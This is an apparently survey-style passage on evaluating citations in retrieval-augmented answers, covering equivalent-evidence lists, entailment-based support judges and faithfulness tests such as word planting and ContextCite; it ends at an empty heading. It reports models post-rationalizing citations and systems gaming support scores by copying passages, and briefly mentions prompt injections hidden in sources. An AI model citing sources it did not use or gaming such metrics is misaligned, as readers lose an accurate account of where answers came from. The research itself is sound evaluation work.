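Somebody therefore has to read the passages, although not necessarily every one. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to share judgments among near-duplicates. The track's passage collection had grown nearly sixteenfold in 2021, and the assessors ran out of budget before finding a reasonably complete set of relevant passages. The following year, software grouped near-duplicate passages, an assessor judged one from each group, and the others received the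 same label. This saves a lot of reading when passages share most of their wording, but the software would probably not group P1 with P3, which gives the same figure in different words.

The organizers also kept a query in the final set of 76 only if fewer than 40% of the passages judged for it were relevant. This made the judgments more complete, but it removed the kind of question for which copies matter most.

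### Organizing the evidence by fact

Listing every complete set of evidence becomes unwieldy when many passages state the same fact. If an answer needs two facts and five passages state each of them, there are 25 pairs to list. Listing the passages separately for each fact takes only ten entries. Yuan and colleagues use separate lists like these to score citations.

They divide the reference answer into fact units, then look for every *instance* of each unit, meaning a text block, chart, group of table cells or other region that establishes the unit by itself. Instances that the benchmark already marks are called gold, and the others are called copies. One of their questions is about how many voters thought a campaign was dirtier than earlier ones. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7 that gives 92%. The same figure appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34,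 so the unit has one gold instance and three copies.

Only strict copies count as full equivalents. Loose copies, which differ from the gold instance in precision or scope, are recorded separately. Regions that establish a unit together but not individually form a *combination*. For example, a reader could calculate the 2025 net income from the revenue and cost passages.

Yuan and colleagues also check the gold passages, and they use the term *contextual gold* for those that state none of the facts the answer needs. Examples are a table caption or a slide title that an annotator marked along with the table or slide. Such a passage may still help a reader find or interpret the evidence.

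The *equivalent evidence set* of a unit *u* consists of its gold instances and strict copies:

$$E(u) = \{\text{gold instances of } u\} \cup \{\text{strict copies of } u\}$$

In the example, the set for the 2024 figure is {P2} and the set for the 2025 figure is {P1, P3}. P4 gives a matching number, but for a different quantity, so it belongs to neither set.

### Three scoring variants

Yuan and colleagues define three variants of gold citation F1, labeled A, C and R. (These labels are unrelated to answers A, B and C and to the set *C* of cited passages.) All three count a cited passage as correct if it is gold or establishes at least one unit by itself. If *V* is the set of all passages that meet this condition, precision is |*C* ∩ *V*| / |*C*|. The variants differ in how they calculate recall.

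| Variant | Recall |
|---|---|
| A | Share of the gold passages that the answer cites |
| C | Share of the gold passages that the answer cites or whose facts its other citations cover |
| R | Share of the fact units that the citations cover |

Citations cover a unit if one of them establishes it alone or if they include every member of a combination that establishes it. Answer A cites P2 and P3. Both are valid, so its precision is 1 under every variant. Variant A gives the answer a recall of 0.5 because it does not cite P1, and F1 is 0.67. Variant C does not count P1 as missing, because P3 covers the only fact that P1 contributes, so F1 rises to 1.

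| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold citation F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variant A | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variant C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variant R | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Listing every passage that states the fact breaks the tie. Answer B stays at 0.5 because P4 is still wrong and no other passage it cites gives the 2025 net income. Answer C no longer loses points for citing P3 as well as P1.

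Variants C and R differ when the gold list includes contextual gold. Suppose the annotators had also marked the heading of the 2025 income statement. Answer A does not cite the heading, so under variant C its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. Under variant R, its F1 is still 1 because the heading states no required fact. Yuan and colleagues use C as their main correction and R as an upper bound, because R both accepts copies and stops requiring passages that the annotators may have had a reason to mark.

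The recall credit also corrects a bias toward redundant citations. Annotators sometimes mark two gold passages for the same fact. If P1, P2 and P3 were all gold, a model that cited only P1 and P2 would get an ordinary F1 of 0.8, and a model that added a redundant citation to P3 would get 1. Variants C and R give both models full marks. On the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues rescored, this change in recall affected the ranking of systems more than accepting copies in precision did.

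Variant C gives lower scores to answers that rely on a combination of passages. Suppose an answer cites P2, the revenue passage and the cost passage. Together they fully support the sentence about net income, so recall is 1. But neither the revenue passage nor the cost passage establishes a unit by itself, so precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5, the same as for answer B. A small change would fix this by counting every passage in a combination as valid when the answer cites the whole combination.

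Like ordinary gold scoring, the variants depend on the facts in the reference answer, so a model that adds a true remark about staffing and cites P5 for it loses precision. The scores also still don't take into account what the model wrote.

### Building the sets automatically

Listing copies for a finished benchmark means searching for them question by question. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, instead find the copies first and then write questions about facts whose locations they know. They applied the method to company filings, US law, patents and Wikipedia, producing 2,418 questions for testing search components. The lists of copies could also be used to score citations.

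The software first cuts the documents into passages of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). A language model splits each passage into atomic facts, such as "NVIDIA purchases memory from SK Hynix Inc." Another step removes trivial statements, details about the document itself and fragments that make no sense on their own. The model then ranks the remaining facts in each passage by five criteria, including how specific they are and whether a question could be based on them, and the software keeps only the top three. In the company filings, this left 6,040 of 42,825 extracted facts, which keeps the search for copies manageable.

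For each remaining fact, the software searches the facts from all other passages for possible copies. An embedding model turns every fact into a list of numbers in such a way that facts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Any fact whose cosine similarity to the target is at least 0.5 becomes a candidate. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, then decides whether each candidate states the same fact as the target:

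$$\mathcal{R}(a) = \{a' : \text{sim}(a, a') \ge 0.5 \text{ and the model judges } a' \text{ equivalent to } a\}$$

where *a* is the target and *a'* is a fact from another passage. The threshold is low because the two stages make different mistakes. If the search lets through the operating income figure in P4, the language model can still reject it. If the search misses P3, nothing later in the process will bring it back.

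The instructions to the model include examples of statements that express the same fact and statements that don't. A 15% rise in revenue in Q3 2023 is the same fact as a fifteen percent rise in the third quarter of 2023. A statement that a patent was filed in 2023 is different from a statement that it was granted in 2023, even though the two share almost every word.

Finally, a stronger model, GPT-5, writes questions that require one to four of these facts, and the gold evidence for each question includes the original passages and all the equivalents. Cho and Lee score a search component by the share of the required information that appears in its top ten results. This is close to variant R's recall, but it uses retrieved passages instead of cited ones. They also use a stricter measure that counts a question as a success only if the top ten results contain all the required information.

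The whole process cost $660.10 for the four collections. Writing and filtering questions accounted for $460.07, while tracking copies cost only $96.73, or about four cents per finished question. Tracking cost $30.93 for the company filings but $2.69 for Wikipedia, where far fewer facts had equivalents to check.

RARE compares facts one pair at a time, so it cannot record combinations of facts. It would not list the revenue and cost passages as evidence for net income, because neither contains a sentence equivalent to the target.

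### What a complete list costs

How much work it takes to find every copy depends mainly on how many passages a model could cite. In MMDocRAG, one of the two benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues studied, each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images. An annotator who checks each candidate against two fact units makes 30 decisions, and the list is then complete apart from mistakes. The other benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, uses whole PDFs, so the annotation relied largely on searching their text. Two human reviewers later checked 15 questions for which this search had found no copies, and both found copies for the same two questions. One copy was the label on a bar in a figure, which a text search could not find.

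When a model can search the whole web, nobody can list every passage that states a fact. Benchmark organizers can still judge the passages that new systems cite, as the FEVER volunteers did, but each passage added to the list changes the scores of earlier systems. Old and new results are comparable only if the organizers kept the earlier systems' citations and score them again.

Even a thorough search requires a rule for what counts as the same fact. Suppose another filing gives the 2025 net income as $11.96 million. A reader would accept it as evidence for "$12 million", and it is more informative than the gold passage. But Yuan and colleagues would class it as a loose copy because its precision differs, and loose copies earn no credit in the main scores. Counting loose copies raises the share of MMDocRAG questions with a valid non-gold passage from 28% to 42%. Thorne and colleagues had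 to make similar distinctions in the guidelines for FEVER, which told annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because she could hold both citizenships.

Any list also becomes outdated as its documents change. Buckley and Voorhees removed documents from their collections at random while keeping the old judgments, and the ranking of systems changed little until about half the documents were gone. New documents are a bigger problem for citation scoring. The company's 2026 report will probably repeat the 2025 net income for comparison, and the list won't include that copy. If the company has corrected the figure, the new passage will contradict the old one. Sources can also disagree at a single point in time. Thorne and colleagues found that one Wikipedia page gave Pakistan the 41st largest GDP and another gave it the 42nd.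 Freezing the documents, as KILT does with its snapshot of Wikipedia, avoids new copies but makes the benchmark less like a live search.

Finally, both recent efforts rely on language models to read the passages. Claude made all of Yuan and colleagues' annotations, and human reviewers checked a sample. Cho and Lee had eight researchers evaluate two of their pipeline's filters, but not the step that determines whether two facts are equivalent. If an error at that step puts a distractor on the list, every model that cites it from then on gets credit.

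However, people can audit a list before anyone uses it, and every system is scored against the same list. That is the main advantage over asking a model to judge each citation as it appears, but it shrinks as the list gets harder to complete. A model that can decide in advance whether P3 states the same fact as P1 could also wait until an answer cites P3 and then check whether P3 supports the sentence. Waiting avoids the search for copies that no system will cite.

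## The case for scoring whether the cited text supports the claim

A reader who follows a citation wants to know whether the passage supports the sentence. On this view, a citation is good if its text establishes the claim, whether or not annotators marked the passage, and a benchmark should test that directly. A support judge reads only the passages the model cited, which are few even if the model searched the whole web.

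### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this view into a standard called *attributable to identified sources* (AIS). A system makes a statement *s* and cites a set *P* of parts of a collection, such as two Wikipedia paragraphs or a few database entries. The statement is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

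A listener would agree that net income rose from $9 million in 2024 to $12 million in 2025 according to P2 and P3, but not according to P2 and P4, because P4 gives operating income. The test therefore distinguishes answers A and B, which have the same gold citation F1.

The listener may combine several parts of the cited text and reason about them. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a Wikipedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never gives his age. In a harder example, the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) support the statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes in total. The listener has to know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are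 for the cinema versions. People differ in what they know and assume, so two careful judges could disagree.

Unlike lists of equivalent passages, the test also gives credit for citing the filing that contains the figure of $11.96 million, for citing the revenue and cost passages together, and for citing P5 to support a true remark about staffing.

AIS does not test whether the source is right. If the chairman's letter misstated the figure, a sentence that repeated the mistake would still be attributable to the letter. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures, so AIS also does not assess whether the model should have cited a better source.

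### An automatic version

Rashkin and colleagues trained people to apply their test. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated it in a benchmark called ALCE. A system receives a question and a collection of 100-word passages. It has to find relevant passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages for each statement (usually a sentence).

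ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of the datasets ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI. QAMPARI's questions ask for lists, such as the films that feature the actress Gong Li. Systems answer the ASQA and QAMPARI questions from 21 million Wikipedia passages and the ELI5 questions from 899 million web passages. The original datasets had no gold passages of the same length as these passages.

The support judge is an entailment model called TRUE. Let φ(*X*, *s*) be 1 if the passages in *X*, joined into one text, entail the statement *s*, and 0 if they don't. For a statement *s<sub>i</sub>* with the cited passages *C<sub>i</sub>*, citation recall is

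$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recall of an answer is the average over its statements, so it measures the share of statements that have full support. Unlike recall in gold citation F1, it is not affected by gold passages that the model left out.

Citation precision is meant to catch citations that contribute nothing. A cited passage *c* is *irrelevant* if it does not entail the statement alone and the other citations still entail the statement without it:

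$$c \text{ is irrelevant} \iff \phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise, its precision is 0. An answer's precision is the average precision of its citations.

The first condition in the definition of "irrelevant" keeps redundant citations from being penalized. Gao and colleagues did not want to require a minimal set of citations, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim, for example in medical advice, and readers may appreciate this. If a model writes "Net income was $12 million in 2025" and cites both P1 and P3, both citations are precise because each passage entails the sentence on its own.

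One system they tested shows how support differs from similarity. It answered from memory, then cited the passage that best matched each statement. On ELI5, its answers contained more of the points in the reference answers than those of ChatGPT working from five retrieved passages (18.6% against 12.0%), but its citation recall was only 15.5, compared with 51.1 for ChatGPT. The best-matching passage usually did not support the statement, even when the statement was correct.

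A support judge also works on questions without gold labels, so a developer can use it while a system is running. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This risks selecting answers on which the judge is wrong. On a sample of ELI5 answers, recall rose by 10.2 points when the entailment model measured it and by 8.9 points when people did, so most of the improvement was real. However, selection did not improve correctness, which fell slightly from 12.0 to 11.4 on the full set of ELI5 questions.

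### Copying the source

The easiest way to write a sentence that a source supports is to copy it from the source. Any text entails itself, so a system that copies a passage and cites it will score almost perfectly on both citation measures, even if the passage does not answer the question.

Gao and colleagues tested two such shortcuts on ASQA. One system returned the top search result as its whole answer, and another returned only the first two sentences of that result. In the table, correctness is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the text, and fluency is a score that compares the text with human answers.

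| System | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Copy the top passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| Copy its first two sentences | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Citation scores cannot detect either shortcut, because the cited passage does support the copied text. The fault is in the answer, so finding it requires a measure of the answer.

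The correctness measure penalizes the two-sentence shortcut, which gives fewer than half as many of the expected answers as ChatGPT. It penalizes copying the whole passage much less, lowering the score by only about five points. The main penalty for copying comes from the fluency measure, which is a weak safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that it is sensitive to length, and they attribute the copied passage's low score to its unnatural length for an answer. A system that trimmed the passage to a normal length but kept the sentences with the answers might do well on all three measures.

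Systems in a competition showed a similar trade-off. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports human judgments of both support and completeness, the share of essential points that an answer fully covers. Of the 20 submissions that assessors judged, the one with the highest support score (0.84) had the lowest completeness (0.06). The most complete submission (0.39) scored only 0.36 on support. A system can thus score high on support even when its answers leave out almost all the essential points.

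The two goals don't always conflict. Another submission scored 0.78 on support and 0.38 on completeness in a partly automated assessment, in which the best completeness score was 0.50.

### Redundant evidence in the example

Answer A cites P2 and P3. Together they entail the sentence about net income, so its recall is 1. Neither passage entails the sentence alone, but removing either one leaves a figure without evidence. Both citations are therefore precise, and precision is also 1.

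Answer B cites P2 and P4, which do not entail the sentence, so its recall is 0. Its precision is also 0, because a citation can be precise only if its statement has full support. P2 therefore gets no credit, although it establishes the 2024 figure.

Answer C cites P1, P2 and P3 and has a recall of 1. P1 alone does not entail the whole sentence, and P2 and P3 still entail it without P1, so P1 counts as irrelevant. P3 counts as irrelevant for the same reason. Only P2 is precise, so C's precision is 1/3. The harmonic mean of its recall and precision is 0.5, lower than its gold citation F1 of 0.8.

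This result is strange because removing both P1 and P3 would leave the 2025 figure unsupported. Each counts as irrelevant only because the other is there. ALCE permits redundant citations if each one supports the whole statement, but it can penalize them when a sentence combines facts from different passages.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can wrongly penalize citations that only partly support a statement. They describe an alternative, from an earlier human evaluation of search engines, that counts such a citation as precise if the citations together fully support the statement and none of them does so alone. All three of C's citations would then count. But automating this rule requires a model that can recognize partial support. No existing entailment model could do this in 2023, and ChatGPT did it poorly.

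FEVER's evidence sets suggest another solution that needs only yes-or-no judgments. A citation could count as precise if it belongs to at least one minimal group of cited passages that entails the statement. In answer C, these groups are {P1, P2} and {P2, P3}, so all three citations would be precise. If C also cited P5, the staffing passage, that citation would still be irrelevant because P5 belongs to no such group.

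The change would add little work. For a statement with three citations, ALCE's rules can already require judgments on all three passages together, on each passage alone and on each pair that remains after removing one. Those seven judgments cover every possible group. Passages that give only vague, partial support would still be penalized. For example, if an answer cited P1, P2 and the company's announcement that net income had grown by about a third, the announcement would count as irrelevant.

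### Grading each citation

With its weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the TREC track avoids all-or-nothing scores. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how the organizers calculated scores for 45 submissions in the track's first year. If *s*(*a*, *d*) is the weight for a sentence *a* and a document *d* cited for it, the two measures are

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum s(a,d)}{\text{number of judged citations}}, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum s(a,d)}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

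The organizers illustrate weighted precision and recall with a three-sentence answer. One passage partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation. The weights add up to 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5.

People and GPT-4o both graded the submissions, but their grades matched only 56% of the time when the people worked from scratch. GPT-4o's instructions borrow the AIS test, suggesting that it consider whether one could accurately put "according to the citation" before the statement. About a quarter of the grades that people gave from scratch (1,652 of 6,742) were for partial support. A judge that could answer only yes or no would have had to count each of these as full support or none.

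To save work, the assessors graded only each sentence's first citation. In 2024, a system could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and an assessor had to read 500 to 1,000 characters for each one. Thakur and colleagues chose to grade one citation per sentence so that they could cover more topics, rather than grade many citations on a few topics.

As a result, precision and recall are equal unless some sentences have no citations. One 2024 submission had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, which implies that roughly a third of its sentences had no citations. Thakur and colleagues say that precision penalizes overcitation, but this rule limits that penalty. If the first citation is good, a model can add 19 useless ones without lowering its score.

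In the net income example, the first citation is P2 in answers A and B and P1 in answer C. Each passage gives one of the two figures, so all three answers get 0.5 for both precision and recall. Grading every citation separately would lower B's precision to 0.25, because P4 supports no part of the sentence. But A's precision would stay at 0.5, although its citations together fully support the sentence.

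A system could get full marks by writing two sentences, one for each year, each with its own citation. The metric therefore favors answers that report one source at a time over answers that combine sources. Letting the judge read all of a sentence's citations together would remove this bias but might make the judge less accurate. Thakur and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once and had the impression that it did better with one, although they report no figures.

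The 2025 track kept the grades, weights and first-citation rule but replaced the short queries of 2024 with requests of two or three sentences that cover several topics. One request covers athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment and training. Answers to such requests probably combine sources more often, which would make the first-citation rule a bigger problem.

The automatic judge also changed, from GPT-4o to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In 2024, some assessors started from GPT-4o's grades and corrected them. For 2025, the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* describes only fully automatic and fully manual grading of support. The manual scores cover 17 requests, compared with 36 topics in 2024.

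The guidelines of the TREC RAG Track (2025) ask participants to list each sentence's citations from strongest to weakest support. If they do, the assessors grade the best citation. This prevents a system from losing points because it happened to list a weaker citation first, but it also lets the system put weak citations where nobody will grade them. The rule does not help with answer A, because its two citations are equally strong.

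### Splitting sentences into claims

C gets low precision under ALCE and A gets half credit under the TREC rule for the same reason: one sentence contains two figures. A scorer can avoid this by splitting the sentence into *atomic claims*, each containing a single fact, and judging every claim against its own citations. ALiiCE, a framework for evaluating citations placed inside sentences, does this by analyzing the sentence's grammar.

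Suppose each answer puts its citations directly after the figure they belong to. All three answers cite P2 after the 2024 figure. After the 2025 figure, answer A cites P3, answer B cites P4, and answer C cites both P1 and P3. The last two rows show the scores from applying ALCE's formulas to the two claims separately.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall, whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
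| ALCE precision, whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| TREC precision and recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall by claim | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision by claim | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Answer C gets full marks because P1 and P3 each entail the claim about 2025. Answer B gets credit for the figure its citation supports but not for the other. The scores also show a developer which half of the sentence needs a better citation.

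The result depends on where the model puts its citations. If all of C's citations come at the end of the sentence, the scorer has to compare all three passages with both claims. P2 then looks irrelevant to the claim about 2025, and P1 and P3 look irrelevant to the claim about 2024. A fair scorer would have to accept a citation that is relevant to at least one claim.

Some claims also can't be split without losing part of their meaning. In the example sentence, the claim that net income *rose* depends on both figures. If the splitter lists the rise as a third claim, no single passage establishes it, and either P1 or P3 can again be removed as long as the other stays. If the splitter leaves it out, the scorer never checks the direction of the change. The two figures are enough to show the direction here, but in "Net income rose because costs fell", a judge could confirm the rise and the fall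 in costs without finding any evidence that one caused the other.

Splitting sentences into claims also changes how much each sentence counts. A sentence with six minor details becomes six claims, while the sentence that answers the question may remain one. A model could raise its average by adding details that are easy to support. Each claim also needs its own judgments, so the work grows with the number of claims.

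### Resolving pronouns

Splitting a sentence, or separating it from the rest of the answer, can make a claim's meaning unclear. Suppose a model writes "Net income was $9 million in 2024. It was $12 million in 2025" and cites passage P4 for the second sentence. If P4 gives operating income of $12 million for 2025, a judge that sees only that sentence and P4 might take "it" to mean operating income and accept the citation.

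Rashkin and colleagues judge what a sentence means in context, which they call its *explicature*. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the judge applies the "according to" test to that. "George Harrison was 25 years old" would not be enough, because it doesn't say when. Their annotators first decide whether they can understand a sentence in context, and only then whether the source supports it.

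The date of the answer is also part of the context. Rashkin and colleagues give the example "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was true when they wrote in 2021 but would have been false in 2010. Similarly, the judge needs to know when the model wrote a sentence about "last year's net income" to decide which report could support it.

The automatic judges in ALCE and the 2024 TREC track receive sentences as the model wrote them. In one TREC answer, the model wrote that "this relationship" inspired Taylor Swift's song "Dear John", and only the previous sentence identifies the relationship as hers with the musician John Mayer. GPT-4o and the human assessor both judged that the citation fully supported the sentence, probably because the cited passage makes clear whom the song is about. Errors would be more likely if the passage discussed several relationships without naming the subject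 of the song.

Pronouns in the passages can also be unclear, especially when software has cut the passages out of longer documents. ALCE adds the document's title to each passage, which often shows who "he" or "she" refers to.

A language model can rewrite sentences as explicatures before they go to the judge, but if it makes a mistake, the judge evaluates a claim the answer never made. The model should therefore be given the question and the earlier sentences, but not the cited passage. A model given P4 might rewrite "it" as "operating income", and the wrong citation would then get full marks.

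## The case for testing whether the model used the passage it cites

A cited passage can support a sentence that the model did not take from it. If a model writes the sentence about net income from memory and then cites P2 and P3, a support judge would give the answer full marks, but anyone who reads a citation as a statement of origin would call those citations false.

Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters whether the model used the passage because P2 and P3 are hard to check in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and misplaced trust can do damage. A reader who can check both might not care, but one who can't fully check a long court judgment relies partly on the belief that the model worked from it. Whether the model used the passage also matters when facts change. If the company corrects its 2025 figure, a model that reads the new filing will report the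 correction, while one that answers from memory will repeat the old figure and may still attach a citation to it.

### Faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it both supports the statement and influences it, so a test of whether the model used the passage supplements a support score rather than replacing it.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin". Document 1 says that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and cites document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. If the model already knew the answer and cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is post-rationalized and wrong. A support judge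 can catch the citation to document 2. But the two answers that cite document 1 are identical, so nobody can tell from the text which citation is faithful.

A system that writes its answer first and searches for passages afterwards can't cite faithfully, because the passages it finds can't have influenced the answer. If a model has the documents in its input as it writes, its citations may or may not be faithful, so they need testing.

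Wallat and colleagues suggest two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, for example from a different document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does. Researchers have tested the second condition by planting words in other passages, and removing passages is closer to a test of the first.

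### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. After the model answered, they took a statement for which it had cited a passage, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended these words to another document and ran the model again. Adding the words doesn't make that document support the statement, so they took a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalization.

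The model cited the document with the planted words in 12% of cases when that document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the model repeated the original statement. Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalization is common, with up to 57% of citations affected.

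Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Their prompt required every sentence to end with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence and inserted them in a different passage. The passage the model originally cited stayed in the input.

In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary.

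### A control without planted words

A model might cite the doctored passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtracted the rate at which this happens:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always chooses the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate for passages from unrelated questions. The model cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 control runs.

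The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked these passages because the original answer cited them, so the control rate is 100% when a citation anywhere in the new answer counts. Planting the words lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, that raw rate would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

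When they counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had planted, the control rate fell almost to zero and the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%. The control does not directly refute the 55% for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues also tried to match the original statement before counting a citation.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the citation followed the planted words. The last three columns are for models that other researchers trained from the same base model to search and answer questions.

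| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Across the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, the base model's citation followed the planted words for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and its answers are longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of these differences explains its low rate.

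These rates are all far below the 57% for Command R+. The two experiments differ in the model, the prompt and the length of the planted text, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but the citation format probably explains part of it. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it can add the doctored document and keep the original citation. With one citation per sentence, the doctored passage has to replace a passage that supports the sentence.

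Training the three search models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, did not make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a change of about seven points. The only statistically significant difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate was three points *higher* than the base model's. They attribute the lack of improvement to the reward, which does not depend on whether a sentence came from the passage cited for it. They suggest planting words during training and penalizing the model when its citation follows the planted words.

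The comparison is limited because the models were trained to run their own searches but here received five fixed passages. Search-R1 also declined to answer as many as 52% of the questions in one dataset. Training might still improve citations when the models search for themselves.

### What planting proves about the original citation

A planting test needs a second run with a different input, so it can't directly show what happened in the first. Suppose the model originally took its answer from the passage about Heath Ledger and cited it. That citation was faithful, even if planted words later lead the model to cite the passage about the cartoon. The 57% is therefore not the share of Command R+'s original citations that were unfaithful.

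The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model could answer every question from memory and then choose passages that support its answers. It would ignore the planted words and pass the test, even though all its citations would be post-rationalized.

Even the citation to the doctored passage may be defensible. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the passage now contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. It is more plausible when the planted text is longer, since "net income of $12 million" at the end of P5 would come close to stating the fact, while "Emperor penguin" states nothing. The model may also have read the planted words as it wrote its second answer, in which case the doctored passage did influence the answer.

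Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes extra text doesn't change where the model gets its answer. Confirming this would require examining the model's internal states.

Planting shows that matching words can be enough to get a passage cited, even when a better one is available. That is a good reason to doubt that citations reliably show where an answer came from, but a developer can't tell from it how many citations are wrong.

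### Removing sources

A more direct test removes a passage and checks what happens to the statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea for *contributive* attribution, which means finding the sources that caused a statement. *Corroborative* attribution means finding sources that support it. When a model misreads a passage and writes something false, no passage supports the statement, but a contributive method can still find the misread passage, which helps a developer fix the error.

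The simplest version is *leave-one-out*. Let *R* be the model's response to a query *Q*, and let *S* be the set of sources in its input, which might be documents or single sentences. The score of source *j* is the fall in the log-probability of the response when that source is missing:

$$\text{score}(j) = \log p(R \mid S, Q) - \log p(R \mid S \setminus \{j\}, Q)$$

The response stays fixed, so the researcher only has to calculate how likely the model was to write those words, rather than compare two differently worded answers. To test one sentence, the researcher uses its probability given the text before it.

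Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every source, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce this, such as calculating the scores with a smaller stand-in model. However, smaller stand-ins produce scores that match those of the model under test less closely.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead remove many sources at once, at random. In each run, every source has an even chance of staying in the input. The vector *v* records the result, with *v<sub>j</sub>* equal to 1 if source *j* stayed and 0 if it did not. They calculate the probability *f*(*v*) of the original response and convert it to a logit, log(*f*/(1 − *f*)), which has no upper or lower limit. Then they fit a linear model to the results of *n* runs:

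$$\min_{w,\,b} \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \text{logit} f(v_i) - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the score of source *j*. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that the penalty also allows a good fit with fewer runs than there are sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 runs for an input of 98 sentences.

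They tested the method on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. With only 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on the model's attention, its gradients or similarity in meaning. It also detected prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a source to control the model. The hidden instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

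Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined a test of use with a test of support. They showed a model only the highest-scoring sources for one of its statements and asked whether the statement was correct. The model judged the accuracy of its statements better this way than when it saw the whole input. If the sources that produced a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong.

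### ProvenAI's four labels

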